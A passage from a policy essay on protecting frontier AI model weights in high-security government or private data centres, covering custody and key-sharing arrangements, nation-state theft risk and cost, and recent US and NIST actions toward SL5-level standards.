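Nevo replies that a government could later require the tools, pay companies to use them or install them itself after it receives a model. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Cheaper electricity is a good incentive because data centres need so much of it, but a subsidy for the whole site could cost more than the security it encourages.

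Agreeing on the trigger in advance would help. For example, a government could sign a contract that requires a developer to move any model that passes a specified test of automated research into an SL5 environment within six months. An outside body would run the test. The developer could still try to avoid the threshold, but it would have to break a contract instead of quietly revising its own policy.

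### Who would control the weights?

The government would own Nevo's full-size facilities, and companies would help run them. If the most capable models existed only there, whoever controlled the government would have great power over those models. A developer that objected to a military or surveillance use might have no practical way to stop it.

Recent US policy makes this more than a theoretical worry. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. EPIC's *White House Publishes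 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a US privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Both commentaries are about the use of AI rather than the custody of weights, but government custody would make the same uses harder to resist.

The government could own the building without having sole control of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations and suggest splitting cryptographic keys so that nobody can act alone. The developer, the government and an independent body could each hold one share, and loading or changing a model would require any two. This would prevent any one party from using the model secretly as long as the hardware was sound, though a government that controlled the building could still seize the machines.

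Such a veto would probably conflict with the June memorandum if the armed forces depended on the model, because the developer and the independent body could together block its use. Shared control is therefore easier to arrange for sites that companies own. Those sites could meet the same standard and accept government testers without giving the government the weights. Private ownership also concentrates power, but in the company, and leaving the weights poorly protected could give the same power to a foreign state. A programme should settle the rules for control before construction starts, while the parties can still withdraw.

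### Can any site keep a state out?

IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. Another such system, even one costing tens of billions, may therefore be less secure than the term "high-security" implies. Putting several companies' models in one place would also create a target valuable enough to justify an OC5 operation.

RAND's design addresses part of this objection. Many government networks serve thousands of people who exchange documents and install software, while an inference centre would do one job and have few routes for data to leave. Stealing a few secret documents is also much easier than moving terabytes through a low-bandwidth link. These are good reasons to expect better results, but they come from the design rather than from tests, and a single corrupt insider could still defeat assumptions that seemed sound.

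Imperfect protection can also be worth buying. Suppose an OC5 operation has an 80 per cent chance of success against an ordinary data centre and a 40 per cent chance against a secure one. If each operation is independent, the attacker needs an average of 1.25 operations to succeed against the ordinary data centre and 2.5 against the secure one. If each operation costs $1 billion, the average cost of a theft doubles from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and each operation may take years. A very rich state might still pay that for one model, but it could not attack as many targets.

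Nevo's quarterly attacks would give better evidence than either side now has. A government should start them at the pilot site and publish at least whether the attackers got a dummy model out. If the attackers succeeded by a route that no affordable change could close, the government could cancel the full-size facilities before spending most of the money.

### What governments have adopted

The US government has adopted SL5 as a goal, though not by name. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for military and intelligence data centres that resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", as quoted in GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. That description matches RAND's OC5 attackers. According to MeriTalk, the defence department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council, NIST and CAISI are to write the technical standards with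 industry.

The first published draft, the Special Publication 800-239 mentioned earlier, is much more modest. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and gives basic recommendations for the differences. It was open for public comment until 25 September 2026. The draft covers only the computing environment. A related project will cover buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff, which are among the routes a state attacker would use.

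NIST held a two-day online workshop on the subject just before it released the draft. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) says the aim was to hear what people in the field need and to discuss future work. Thiergart gave a talk on the SL5 standard, and RAND gave one on SL3. Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, presented a framework for a wider data centre standard. Luis Cosio of the Task Force presented AI705, an adaptation of the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. AI705 covers radio emissions from AI data centres, so it might supply the shielding requirements that the Task Force's first draft left open. The workshop didn't choose between the competing standards.

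The June memorandum comes closer to a research programme. It orders the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Nevo and DARPA make the same argument for public funding. The memorandum also orders a roadmap for computing facilities with high security requirements.

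| Area of Nevo's programme | Official action so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Permission for joint research with companies | A public budget for that research |
| Software | Basic recommendations in NIST's draft | Tools for proving AI companies' software secure |
| Staff | Permission to help companies vet employees | Changes to the law, if vetting needs them |
| Buildings | An order to write a roadmap | Money for a pilot site |
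| Operations | Permission for joint attack exercises and shared intelligence | A duty to fix what the exercises find |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of the memorandum, describes it as "driving the buildout" of high-security facilities. The memorandum says only that the roadmap should include commissioning them, if Congress provides the money. The roadmap was due on 3 September 2026 and the partnerships on 3 October. It isn't publicly clear whether the agencies met either deadline, and they may keep some of the results secret. They could probably start a feasibility study or a small joint project with existing funds, but a full-size facility would need a new appropriation.
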